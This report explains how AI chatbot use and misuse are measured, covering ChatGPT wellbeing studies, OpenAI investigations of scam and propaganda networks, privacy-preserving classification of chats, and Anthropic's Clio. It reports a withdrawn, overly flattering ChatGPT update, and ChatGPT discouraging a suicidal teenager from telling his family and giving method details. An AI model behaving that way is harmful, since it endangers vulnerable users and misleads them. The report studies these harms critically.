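The researchers had checked each classifier on only a small set of examples, and they treat the results as a description of broad patterns rather than a precise account of any one chat. The analysis covered only English transcripts from Advanced Voice Mode, in which users talk to ChatGPT aloud. They compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had been among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

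Power users triggered every classifier more often than the random sample did, and some classifiers more than twice as often. But of the roughly 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English, most triggered a typical classifier in fewer than 1 percent of their conversations, if at all. Only the top tenth triggered it regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would almost completely hide this small group.

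The survey drew 4,076 responses, 2,333 from the random sample and 1,743 from power users. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority in either group did. Respondents chose to answer a pop-up on the website, so they may not be typical. The researchers could compare survey answers with labels for about 400 users. Those who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often, which is modest evidence that the labels capture something users notice themselves.

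The second paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports a randomized trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, practical topics or no set topic, which made nine groups of about 109 people. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use of the chatbot.

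After four weeks, the participants were on average a little less lonely, but they also socialized less. The revised version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports no significant effects of the assigned voice or topic. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes whatever their group. The correlation between time spent and change in socializing was −0.22, so time spent accounts for about 5 percent of the differences between participants in that change.

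The March version was more favorable to voice, reporting that voice users did better than text users when the researchers adjusted for time spent. That adjustment weakens the comparison, because the assigned voice may affect how long people talk. Among the top tenth of participants by usage, the most common condition was the engaging voice with no set topic.

All participants used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether it made them less lonely or they would have become less lonely anyway. The researchers also didn't assign the amount of use beyond the daily minimum, so heavy use may have made people withdraw from others, or people who were already withdrawing may have used ChatGPT more. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. OpenAI didn't act on one idea from the study, reminding people in very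 long sessions to take a break, until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

### Did ChatGPT cause the distress?

Ordinary usage data can be misleading about causes, as research on voice shows. In an early sample of 398,707 chats, Phang and colleagues found that most of their classifiers responded three to ten times as often to voice conversations as to text. In the trial, which randomly assigned who got a voice, they found no clear evidence that voice led to more emotional conversations. They attribute the difference in the early sample to people who want emotional contact choosing to talk aloud. Similarly, people who are already suicidal may choose to confide in ChatGPT.

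NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes one such user, Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29. She told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend. A classifier that flagged her messages would have been right about her state of mind, but the flag could not have shown what caused her suicidal thoughts or whether she would have told a person without a chatbot to talk to.

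In other cases, ChatGPT's answers are part of the evidence. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him instructions for a method. His parents are suing OpenAI. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases can show how a chatbot responded to someone, but not how common such harm is.

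A rate of 0.15 percent could occur even if ChatGPT affected nobody's mental health. In the United States, 12.6 percent of people aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, according to National Alliance on Mental Illness figures cited by Platformer. If each of them mentioned it to ChatGPT in one week of the year, about 0.24 percent of the age group would do so in an average week. The comparison is rough, since young Americans differ from ChatGPT's users worldwide and serious thoughts are more common than explicit plans. It also doesn't rule out harm. Without ChatGPT's influence, the rate might have been 0.14 percent or 0.16 percent, and with 800 million users, either difference would be 80,000 people a week.

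OpenAI argues mainly that distress exists in every society, so a product with this many users will encounter it. The company doesn't deny that the chatbot can make things worse, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that there could be "serious problems" for a very small percentage of users in fragile mental states. Mental health professionals told the Times that this may understate the risk, because studies suggest that 5 to 15 percent of the population could be prone to delusional thinking. That range doesn't contradict OpenAI's 0.07 percent, which counts people who showed signs in a particular week, but it better indicates how many people an overly agreeable chatbot could affect. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard has seen a sharp rise in cases of chatbots reinforcing delusions and wants more research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for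 mental health conversations*.

OpenAI could gather better evidence from tests it already runs. Before it releases an update, it gives different versions to different groups of users and compares how they respond. In April 2025 it released a version that users had preferred and come back to more often, then withdrew it within days because it was excessively flattering. If OpenAI also compared signs of psychosis or dependence between randomly chosen groups, a clear difference would be evidence that one version was causing more of them. Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional well-being, which limits what OpenAI could test deliberately. But OpenAI already compares versions, and it could count these signs using only labels on conversations. Even then, OpenAI could not tell from the data whether someone who stopped writing to ChatGPT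 after getting worse had instead recovered.

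## How do scammers, propagandists and hackers use ChatGPT, and how are they found?

A scam center may use dozens of ChatGPT accounts, and much of that use is routine, such as translating messages, adding up figures and writing notices to staff. OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team connects such accounts. Its principal investigator, Ben Nimmo, used to lead threat intelligence at Meta, according to OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025).

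OpenAI's investigators read what suspect accounts write. Its case reports, published since February 2024, quote users' prompts and reproduce documents that scammers pasted into ChatGPT, with personal details blacked out. So staff also read about the victims, many of whom may never have used ChatGPT.

The cases from 2025 and 2026 divide the work roughly like this:

| Purpose | Typical tasks for ChatGPT | Typical tasks for other tools and people |
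|---|---|---|
| Scams | Translating chats, writing ads, inventing personas, making fake documents | Showing ads, messaging victims, collecting money |
| Covert influence | Writing comments, polishing articles, reporting to superiors | Running fake accounts and websites, placing articles |
| Hacking | Refining malicious code, writing deceptive emails | Running the attack with existing hacking tools |
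| Surveillance by states | Editing reports, drafting proposals | Monitoring and profiling people |

### A fake dating agency

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) divides a typical scam into three steps. The scammer contacts a stranger (the "ping"), stirs up a strong emotion such as love or fear (the "zing"), and takes the stranger's money (the "sting"). One of the report's cases is Date Bait, a network that targeted young men in Indonesia.

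The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements and design a logo for a fake dating agency, and paid to show the ads on social media. The ads led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to the messaging app Telegram. There, human staff used ChatGPT and some automation to continue the conversation, and pressed each man to pay for a series of "tasks". When a victim had paid as much as he could, they blocked him.

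OpenAI doesn't say what first drew its attention to Date Bait, but the accounts contained plenty of evidence. Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers used ChatGPT to translate their messages to each other. Some users had it write daily reports listing each victim, the staff assigned to him and a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to extract at the end. One user gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. OpenAI concluded that the network very likely operated from Cambodia. It banned the accounts and a customer that used its models through the API, the interface for developers.

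OpenAI thinks the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. However, its main evidence is the scammers' own messages, which suggest they took in thousands of dollars a day, and OpenAI couldn't verify them. OpenAI's caption for one letter also converts a demand for 20.5 million rupiah to $12,000, when it was worth only about $1,200.

Outside evidence is stronger for False Witness, another network that probably operated from Cambodia. It targeted fraud victims, offering to recover their losses through at least six invented law firms and charging fees in advance. The scammers used ChatGPT to translate messages, write in the style of a lawyer and produce fake bar association cards. The FBI, which they also impersonated, has warned the public about the scam, as has at least one real law firm whose name they used.

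### The scam center in Poipet

In another Cambodian case, OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (31 July 2026). The lead pointed to a network of accounts probably run from in or near Poipet, a city on the Thai border known for its scam compounds.

The network ran romance, investment, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time. Its members used ChatGPT to invent personas, translate conversations and create images of passports, legal notices and trading screens. They talked to victims on messaging apps and told them to send deposits or pay fake fines. OpenAI and a messaging company would each normally see only part of such a scam, because the drafts are in ChatGPT and the conversations with victims are on the messaging app.

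Investigators also found records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and conversations that mentioned detention and escape. Criminal groups in the region are known to lure people with job offers and then force them to run scams. OpenAI couldn't determine any particular user's circumstances, but a message that a classifier correctly flags as fraud could have been typed by someone held prisoner.

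OpenAI banned the accounts, took steps to make it harder for the group to return, and shared information with other companies and the authorities. The scammers' messages suggest that they targeted hundreds of people and that some lost thousands of dollars, but as with Date Bait, OpenAI could not verify the losses.

### From one account to a network

Investigators often connect accounts by searching the internet for text that ChatGPT wrote. In a case OpenAI named Fish Food, a user produced seven tweets with one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The user belonged to a group linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. Exact matches like these are strong evidence of a connection, since strangers rarely write the same sentences by chance. However, OpenAI could not establish how the text got from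 the user to the six accounts.

Other connections come from behavior and infrastructure. Trolling Stone was a campaign in support of Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. Its ChatGPT users were in several countries, very likely including Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay. Facebook publicly listed managers in the same three countries for a set of supposedly Argentine news pages, all registered within two days. Another link came from a chat in which a Russian-speaking user asked ChatGPT to translate instructions that appeared to be for a colleague in Pakistan.

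Some clues are weaker evidence than they seem. Reports on Russian operations usually mention that the operators used VPNs, which hide a user's location. But OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, so anyone there needs a VPN to use ChatGPT, including a student who wants help with homework.

An invented example shows how much clues can differ in strength. Suppose one in 1,000 Russian-speaking users works for a propaganda operation. Half of these propagandists ask for batches of comments in the voices of different Americans, and so do 1 percent of other users. Someone who makes this request has about a 5 percent chance of being a propagandist, which is far too low for a ban. Now suppose the comments also turn up word for word on fake accounts, which happens to half of the propagandists but only one in 100,000 other users. If the two clues are independent, the chance rises above 99.9 percent.

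OpenAI sometimes acts on less evidence. In February it reported banning a few accounts that had drafted emails inviting American officials and policy analysts to do paid consulting. The users wrote in the Chinese characters typical of the mainland, mostly during business hours there, but posed as a Hong Kong company. OpenAI suspected an attempt to recruit sources for a foreign intelligence service. It conceded that some requests resembled ordinary recruitment, and it didn't know whether anyone had sent the emails.

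Tips from other companies can also start propaganda investigations. A tip from Meta led OpenAI to a single account, probably in Russia, that was used to write articles for African news sites. Many of the articles appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. Investigators searched the university's library and a Norwegian research database for Godsin and found nothing. A photo said to show him matched the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

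*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an August 2026 investigation that led from ChatGPT to the wider internet. While looking into AI-generated social media posts, OpenAI came across the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel. ChatGPT had written posts promoting the institute, but not the articles on its website. Investigators checked 36 of those articles and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere, and some of the copies named the wrong author. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that researchers the institute listed as affiliates say they had no connection to it.

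### Dark Clark and the school in Peru

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes the influence operation with the widest reach so far. OpenAI called it Dark Clark after "Mia Clark", an invented person whom Russian operators apparently used to control the Social Research Center, a research organization in Latin America. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the center published more than 60 articles, many containing original research. Its researchers apparently didn't know they were working for Russians.

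News coverage of the case doesn't mention what first alerted OpenAI to the accounts, but it does describe what investigators found in them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it. The exceptions included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the operation's false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

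In one report, the operators said they had posed as an education authority in Lima in May 2026 and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine. The events were to feature Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. Investigators compared the report with press coverage. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) cites a Peruvian outlet's description of one such event and a Polish article about it. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban for people who profess support for Bandera.

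The press coverage confirms that an event took place and that a politician reacted. But in NPR's account, the claim that the operators' email caused the event comes from the operators themselves. They had a reason to exaggerate because they reported to a boss, and OpenAI found that they also took credit for things they hadn't done.

That habit also makes the operators harder to identify. They claimed credit for activities that others had linked to Politology, a Russian influence network with roots in the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin's organization. OpenAI could not determine whether they belonged to Politology or were only boasting of its work. It banned the accounts and informed the authorities.

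### What Category 5 means

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads beyond the accounts and communities where it started. Nimmo devised the scale in 2020, before joining OpenAI.

| Category | What the operation achieves | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays in one community on one platform | Chinese comments on American technology and tariffs |
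| 2 | Appears on several platforms without spreading further, or spreads on only one | Comments by an Iranian operation |
| 3 | Spreads among communities on several platforms | Fish Food; the Burke Institute |
| 4 | Gets into mainstream media | Trolling Stone; articles by the Iranian operation |
| 5 | Gets a public figure, such as a politician or celebrity, to spread or respond to it | Dark Clark |
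| 6 | Leads to a policy change or other concrete action, or to a call for violence | None |

None of the operations in OpenAI's first report on covert influence, in May 2024, scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. Ratings have risen since then, but OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, so the rise doesn't show that influence operations in general have become more successful.

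The scale doesn't measure audience size or whether anyone changed their mind. One Fish Food tweet had more than 150,000 views, yet the operation was only in Category 3. Trolling Stone's Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions, but the operation reached Category 4 because regional news sites in Argentina published some of its articles. A single success can determine the rating, so Dark Clark would drop out of Category 5 if the school in Lima had planned its event without the Russians' email.

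The rating also applies to the whole operation, including everything done without AI. Dark Clark's operators mostly used ChatGPT for paperwork, so the operation's Category 5 rating is not evidence that ChatGPT has made propaganda more powerful.

### When the user works for the police

OpenAI also learned of a Chinese operation from reports that a user asked ChatGPT to polish. The reports covered "cyber special operations" against critics of the government, and described 300 operators in one province, thousands of fake accounts and officials who posed as American immigration officers to intimidate a dissident. OpenAI banned the user's account, which was linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement.

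OpenAI could check some of these claims. One report described spreading a false announcement that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, with pictures of a gravestone. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported on such a hoax in October 2023. Investigators could not verify other claims, especially those about events offline. Most of the posting seems to have achieved little. By the user's own figures, fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms received over 300 shares or comments.

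In October 2025 the same user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the operation went ahead. About two weeks later the user came back with a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. This later request helped investigators find the campaign's hashtag on several websites, where the posts had attracted hardly any attention.

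The police appear to have relied on other tools to monitor and profile people, including Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen that they ran on their own computers. But ChatGPT users have also asked for help with surveillance. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes a user who wanted a concept for a system that would collect posts by "key persons" and send risk alerts. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing data but no ideas for collecting it. Earlier, Chinese government entities had asked for help with a proposal to track the travel of people classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk.

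OpenAI sees such requests only when someone brings them to ChatGPT, so its evidence on state surveillance is mostly about plans and reports. The surveillance itself happens on systems OpenAI can't access.

### Does AI only speed up old methods?

OpenAI has repeatedly found that AI makes existing methods faster without creating new ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) described offenders who added AI to their usual ways of working. A year later, OpenAI concluded much the same about Dark Clark and the Iranian operation, which it thought closely resembled complex operations from before AI.

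The most popular tweet in the Fish Food batch had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827. The size of the existing audience probably explains most of the difference. In a 2024 story carried by LAist, Nimmo said that AI increases the volume of propaganda and improves translations but doesn't solve the problem of getting people to see it. Still, ChatGPT wrote all the tweets in the batch, so comparing them can't show whether they did better or worse than tweets written by people.

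The Iranian operation is a partial exception. Posing as journalists is an old trick, but these operators may not have managed it without AI. They used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to write to editors as seven invented journalists. They placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI was more than a shortcut here, because an Iranian operation would have struggled to write such convincing English a few years ago.

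DiResta (2026) argues in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains uncertain.

Most of the methods used in scams are familiar too. The romance scammers in OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) were already using ChatGPT to translate and write short comments in Japanese, Chinese and English. Date Bait's automated receptionist went further, doing a job that a person would otherwise have done.

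AI can also lead to more crime by making existing methods cheaper, so that scams that used to lose money become profitable. Suppose a scammer makes $300 from one conversation in 100, and each conversation costs $5 in wages. The scammer loses $200 on every 100 conversations. If AI cuts the cost of each conversation to $1, the same scam makes a profit of $200.

The finding has less support in hacking, though the cases from 2025 fit it. Russian-language groups tried to refine parts of their malware, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025), and Chinese-language users wanted help with phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords or other access). But none of the seven operations in OpenAI's February 2026 report is a case of breaking into computers, and the company's reports from June to October discussed here are about scams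 and propaganda. These reports can't show whether the finding still holds for hackers using the much stronger models of late 2026.

A case from 2026 suggests that hackers may be able to use AI to do part of their work, not just to get advice. An attacker used Claude agents, which carry out a series of steps themselves, and ARTEX, an AI tool for testing computer security, against South Korean banks, according to a BleepingComputer story summarized by Bot Mutiny. It is unclear how much of the attack the agents carried out alone, and the techniques may have been old ones. The case involved Anthropic's model, not ChatGPT, and researchers found records of the Claude sessions in folders that the attacker had left open to the internet.

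OpenAI sees only part of how AI is used, even in the operations it investigates. A Russian operation that it had exposed in 2024 returned a year later and made videos with other companies' AI tools, according to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025). An operation that uses ChatGPT only for reports may use another model for much more. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in concluding that ChatGPT gives criminals little they didn't already have, which is a reason to take outside researchers such as Linvill seriously when they disagree.

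### Why 40 networks is not a rate

By October 2025 OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40 networks since its first threat report. By October 2026 it had exposed 30 covert influence operations, a narrower category. Neither number measures how common misuse is.

The single account behind Manuel Godsin's articles counts as one network, and so does the whole Poipet scam center. The number of networks also depends on how many investigators OpenAI employs, which tips it receives and which cases it publishes. Careless operators, such as the scammer who wanted tax advice, are probably easier to catch than careful ones, so the published cases may not be typical.

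In principle, two companies could estimate how many networks they had both missed. Suppose OpenAI finds 20 networks that use both ChatGPT and Facebook, Meta finds 15, and five are on both lists. OpenAI has then found a third of the networks Meta found. If the companies searched independently, OpenAI probably found about a third of all such networks, so there are about 60 in total. The two companies found 30 of them between them, so they both missed about 30.

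But the companies give each other tips. If Meta tells OpenAI about five more of the networks it has found, OpenAI's list grows to 25 and the overlap to ten. The same calculation then gives only about 38 networks, even though there are still 60. Sharing leads helps the companies catch more networks, but it makes the number they have missed harder to estimate.

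## How can a million chats be classified without anyone reading them?

A random sample of messages can show how common a kind of use is, unlike the cases that investigators find. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, drew such a sample for *How People Use ChatGPT* without reading any of the messages. They wanted to learn what people use ChatGPT for and what economic value it has, not to find misuse.

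### From a message to five labels

The researchers picked about 1.1 million conversations at random from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025, and then one message from each. A language model called Privacy Filter removed names and other identifying details. Five classifiers, also language models, then labeled the message according to written instructions:

- whether it was related to paid work
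- its topic, from a list of 24
- whether the user was asking for information, wanted ChatGPT to do a task, or was only expressing something
- the work activity it matched, from a list of 332 supported by the US Department of Labor
- whether the user seemed satisfied with the answer

A message such as "10 more" is unclear by itself, so the classifiers also received up to ten earlier messages from the conversation. The satisfaction classifier received the next two messages as well. Many messages are instructions, and a model told to label "translate this letter" might translate the letter instead. OpenAI therefore instructed the model not to carry out any requests in the conversation.

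Here is how an invented version of the question about a missing person might change on its way through:

| Stage | What is left |
|---|---|
| Original message | "Julia leaves the clinic on Elm Street at six. How long could she be gone before anybody started looking?" |
| After Privacy Filter | "[Name] leaves the clinic on [street] at six. How long could she be gone before anybody started looking?" |
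| After the classifiers | Not work; asking; specific information |

The researchers saw only labels like those in the last row. Labels from a fixed list can't contain Julia's name, even if Privacy Filter misses it. The instructions for work activities also call for a one-sentence explanation, which could repeat a detail from the message. But Chatterji and colleagues state that people saw only the final classifications, and the software they used didn't display the text of messages.

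Taking one message per conversation can undercount topics that people discuss at length. Suppose nine conversations contain two messages each about recipes and a tenth contains 82 about being lonely. Loneliness accounts for 82 percent of the messages, but this method would put its share at about 10 percent. The researchers weighted their sample to match the total number of messages sent each day, but that doesn't correct for differences in length between conversations on the same day. If people write more messages per conversation about their feelings than about recipes, the study understates how much of ChatGPT's traffic is emotional.

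### Checking the labels on public chats

The researchers had promised not to read users' private messages, so they tested the classifiers against human labels on conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats whose users had agreed to share them for research. The test used only 149 conversations, according to *How People Use ChatGPT*, a Thoughtful Technologist blog post that criticizes the method.

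The post also gives two figures for how well the human labelers agreed with one another. Both use kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa was 0.46 for topics. If two labelers would pick the same topic by chance 20 percent of the time, they agreed on about 57 percent of the conversations. Kappa was lowest for user satisfaction, at 0.13. If chance agreement was 40 percent, the labelers would have agreed only about 48 percent of the time. The study's finding that satisfied users outnumbered dissatisfied ones by more than four to one is therefore much less reliable than its figures on topics.

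Low agreement doesn't always mean that somebody made a mistake. The blogger's test message asked how to make an email look more professional. The model labeled it "asking" and the blogger considered it "doing", and both labels are reasonable. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that they never observe a user's true intention, but say that the model's labels correlate highly with people's.

An outside test gives some support to the list of topics by showing that people can apply a similar one fairly consistently. For *ShareChat* (2025), two people sorted 100 English messages into 24 similar topics, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.70. A small open model then matched their agreed labels 82 percent of the time. The test used a different model and different chats, so it doesn't show how consistently OpenAI's classifier applies its list.

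WildChat also differs from ordinary ChatGPT use. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) applied the same categories to 37,845 Australian WildChat conversations and found that most were work-related. In OpenAI's sample, only 27 percent of messages in June 2025 were work-related. A paper on donated chats, also titled *How people use ChatGPT*, estimates that WildChat overstates programming by a factor of four to seven compared with a broader sample. A classifier that does well on programmers' questions may do worse on other people's.

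The check is weakest for rare topics. The classifier labeled only 1.9 percent of ChatGPT messages as about relationships and personal reflection. At that rate, 149 conversations would include about three examples, far too few to estimate how many such messages the classifier misses.

### The data clean room

The researchers needed information from outside ChatGPT to find out how use varied with users' jobs and education. A vendor collected it from public sources for about 130,000 users. The researchers also classified 1.58 million messages from these users, which may be why OpenAI's announcement, *How people are using ChatGPT*, mentions 1.5 million conversations.

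They combined the two sets of data in a data clean room, a computing environment in which neither side can see or copy the other's individual records. A committee of six coauthors had to agree to each query that used the vendor's data, and the vendor had to approve the code before it ran. The vendor approved only code that returned results for groups of at least 100 users. If the data included 99 anesthesiologists, the results would leave them out or count them among "medical professionals". The vendor deleted its data when the study ended.

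A minimum group size isn't enough by itself to protect privacy. Someone could request a total for 101 doctors, then for 100 of them, and subtract to learn about the doctor left out. Both requests would meet the minimum, so human review of the queries also helps.

The same minimum makes rare problems hard to study. For example, 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, about 91 of these 130,000 people would show them, too few to report even as a single group, let alone by occupation.

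### What 1.9 percent includes

Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9 percent of messages, and games and role play for 0.4 percent. At the June 2025 volume, these shares amount to about 50 million and 10 million messages a day.

Wrong labels matter much more than sampling error, which is only about 0.03 percentage points with a sample this large. If the classifier put one in 100 messages on other subjects into the relationships category, those mistakes would make up about half of the 1.9 percent.

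Many messages in the category have nothing to do with distress. The examples in OpenAI's instructions include "Im feeling worried", but also a question about a tenth anniversary and a message from someone happy about a promotion. Emotional messages can also be put in other categories. A request for tips on reducing stress counts as health and self-care, and "I want you to be my AI girlfriend" counts as role play. A goodbye letter from someone planning suicide might count as personal writing.

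The study contradicts a well-known claim that therapy and companionship are the most common use of generative AI. That claim came from a hand-collected set of online articles and posts on sites such as Reddit. People are more likely to post about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than about one that shortened an email, so a random sample of messages is better evidence of which uses are common.

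Donated chats suggest that personal expression may be more common in some places. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their full chat histories, 202,590 conversations in all. In every country, the share of conversations in which users mainly expressed themselves grew from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more. In OpenAI's sample, 13.8 percent of messages were in this category in late June 2025. The two studies use the same categories, but one counts conversations and the other counts messages, and their dates differ. The donors were also people who do small paid tasks online. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also found uses that OpenAI's categories are too general to show, such as religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan and self-reflection in Brazil.

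### Who is missing from the sample

The study can't measure misuse, partly because of whom it leaves out. Most of the exclusions have good reasons, such as respecting a user's choice to delete a chat, but they may bias an estimate of misuse in different directions:

| Left out | Likely effect on an estimate of misuse | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | Too low | Misuse is a main reason for bans |
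| Deactivated accounts | Unclear | Offenders may abandon accounts, but ordinary users also leave |
| Deleted chats | Probably too low | People have more reason to delete incriminating chats, though some only want a tidy list |
| Users who opted out of training | Probably too low | Careful offenders may opt out, but so may lawyers and others with honest secrets |
| Self-declared minors | Too low for cheating at school, slightly too high for adult crimes such as scams | Teenagers misuse ChatGPT in different ways from adults |
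| Logged-out users | Unclear | Anonymity may attract offenders, but also people with one quick question |

Of the accounts missing from the sample, banned ones matter most, because leaving them out makes misuse look rarer than it is. Suppose that one account in 1,000 is used for fraud, and that OpenAI bans four fifths of these accounts before researchers draw their sample. The researchers would find fraud in only about one account in 5,000. If OpenAI banned nine tenths instead, they would find it in about one in 10,000. Fraud would seem to have halved, even though just as many people had tried it.

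Leaving out minors also means the figures on personal conversations can't show how often teenagers write about self-harm. Some teenagers remain in the sample because they gave a false age.

The study also covers only consumer plans. If people misuse ChatGPT less at work than at home, leaving out business accounts makes misuse look more common than it is across all of ChatGPT. The study also excludes developers who use OpenAI's models through the API, so it could not have included the API customer behind Date Bait's fake dating agency.

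### A scam can count as translation

Even if the researchers had included every account, their labels would not have shown which messages were harmful, because the topic classifier records what kind of help a user wants. A scammer who has ChatGPT translate a message to a victim correctly gets the label "translation", as does a tourist who has it translate a menu. Writing malware is also correctly labeled "computer programming", and adding up stolen money is correctly labeled "mathematical calculation".

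The longer list of work activities has the same problem. One entry, "Investigate individuals' background, behavior, or activities", fits a reporter checking a source and might also fit a man stalking his former partner.

This limit comes from the labels, not the method. The same process works with any category that can be described in writing, and Phang and colleagues had already used a similar process to look for signs of emotional dependence. OpenAI could add a label for fraud and include banned accounts, but it would still have to deal with false flags and with messages that look innocent when seen apart from the rest of the scam.

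### OpenAI's later figures

OpenAI produces its Signals statistics in much the same way. The first version, from February 2026, covered 100,000 messages a month from July 2024 to December 2025 and used the same classifiers and exclusions. According to its *Download data and methodology*, OpenAI sampled messages directly instead of picking one from each conversation, which changed some of the shares. Sampling directly avoids the problem with long conversations, but it also means that a difference between the study and Signals may not reflect a real change in use.

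Signals adds differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one message can change a published result. OpenAI adds random noise to the counts before it calculates percentages. A number called epsilon, which OpenAI set to 2, determines how strong the protection is. At that setting, adding or removing one message can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4, apart from a tiny allowance for exceptions. A smaller epsilon would protect users better but require more noise. Because the guarantee applies to each message separately, it is weaker for a person with several messages in the sample.

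The latest release, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), came out on 26 October and covers messages up to September 2026. It still leaves out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and still has no topic for harm. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that multimedia, mainly creating and analyzing images, has reached 7.8 percent of messages. That category would include both birthday cards and the fake passports that the scammers in Poipet made.

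Signals can't show whether the 1.9 percent share for relationships and personal reflection has changed, because the published files combine the 24 topics into seven. That topic is now part of "self-expression", along with role play and small talk.

The monthly samples are also too small to track rare problems. If 0.01 percent of messages contain signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimated in 2025, a sample of 100,000 would include about 10 such messages. By chance alone, that number would often be as low as 7 or as high as 13, so a real increase of a third could easily go unnoticed from one month to the next.

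## How can developers find kinds of misuse they did not expect?

A classifier finds only what someone has already defined. OpenAI's investigators, for example, weren't yet looking for psychological distress when the company learned, partly from users' emails, that some people were losing touch with reality.

Developers can also sort chats without a list of categories. Software groups similar chats, and people look through the groups for anything unexpected. The best-documented system of this kind is Clio, which Anthropic built for its chatbot Claude and made public in December 2024. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works. The misuse the researchers found was all on Claude, which has different users and rules, so their results can't show what people do on ChatGPT.

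### How Clio groups chats

Clio starts by having a small Claude model answer questions about each chat, such as what the user wanted and which language they used. The model describes the request in at most two sentences. Its instructions are to leave out names, places and other identifying details, but to be specific about anything harmful.

A second model turns each description into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. Descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm then sorts the vectors into a chosen number of groups, k. It starts with k centers and assigns each vector to the nearest one. It then moves each center to the average of its vectors, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Clio may use thousands of groups. Anthropic keeps the exact values of k secret because spammers could use them to work out how much activity would go unnoticed.

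Six invented chats illustrate how this might reveal fake reviews. For simplicity, each vector has only two numbers. The first measures how much the description is about writing reviews, and the second measures how much it is about teeth.

| Account | Description of the chat | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write a glowing review of a dental clinic as a nervous patient | (9, 8) |
| B | Write a glowing review of a dental clinic as a grandmother | (8, 9) |
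| C | Write a glowing review of a dental clinic with a few typos | (10, 7) |
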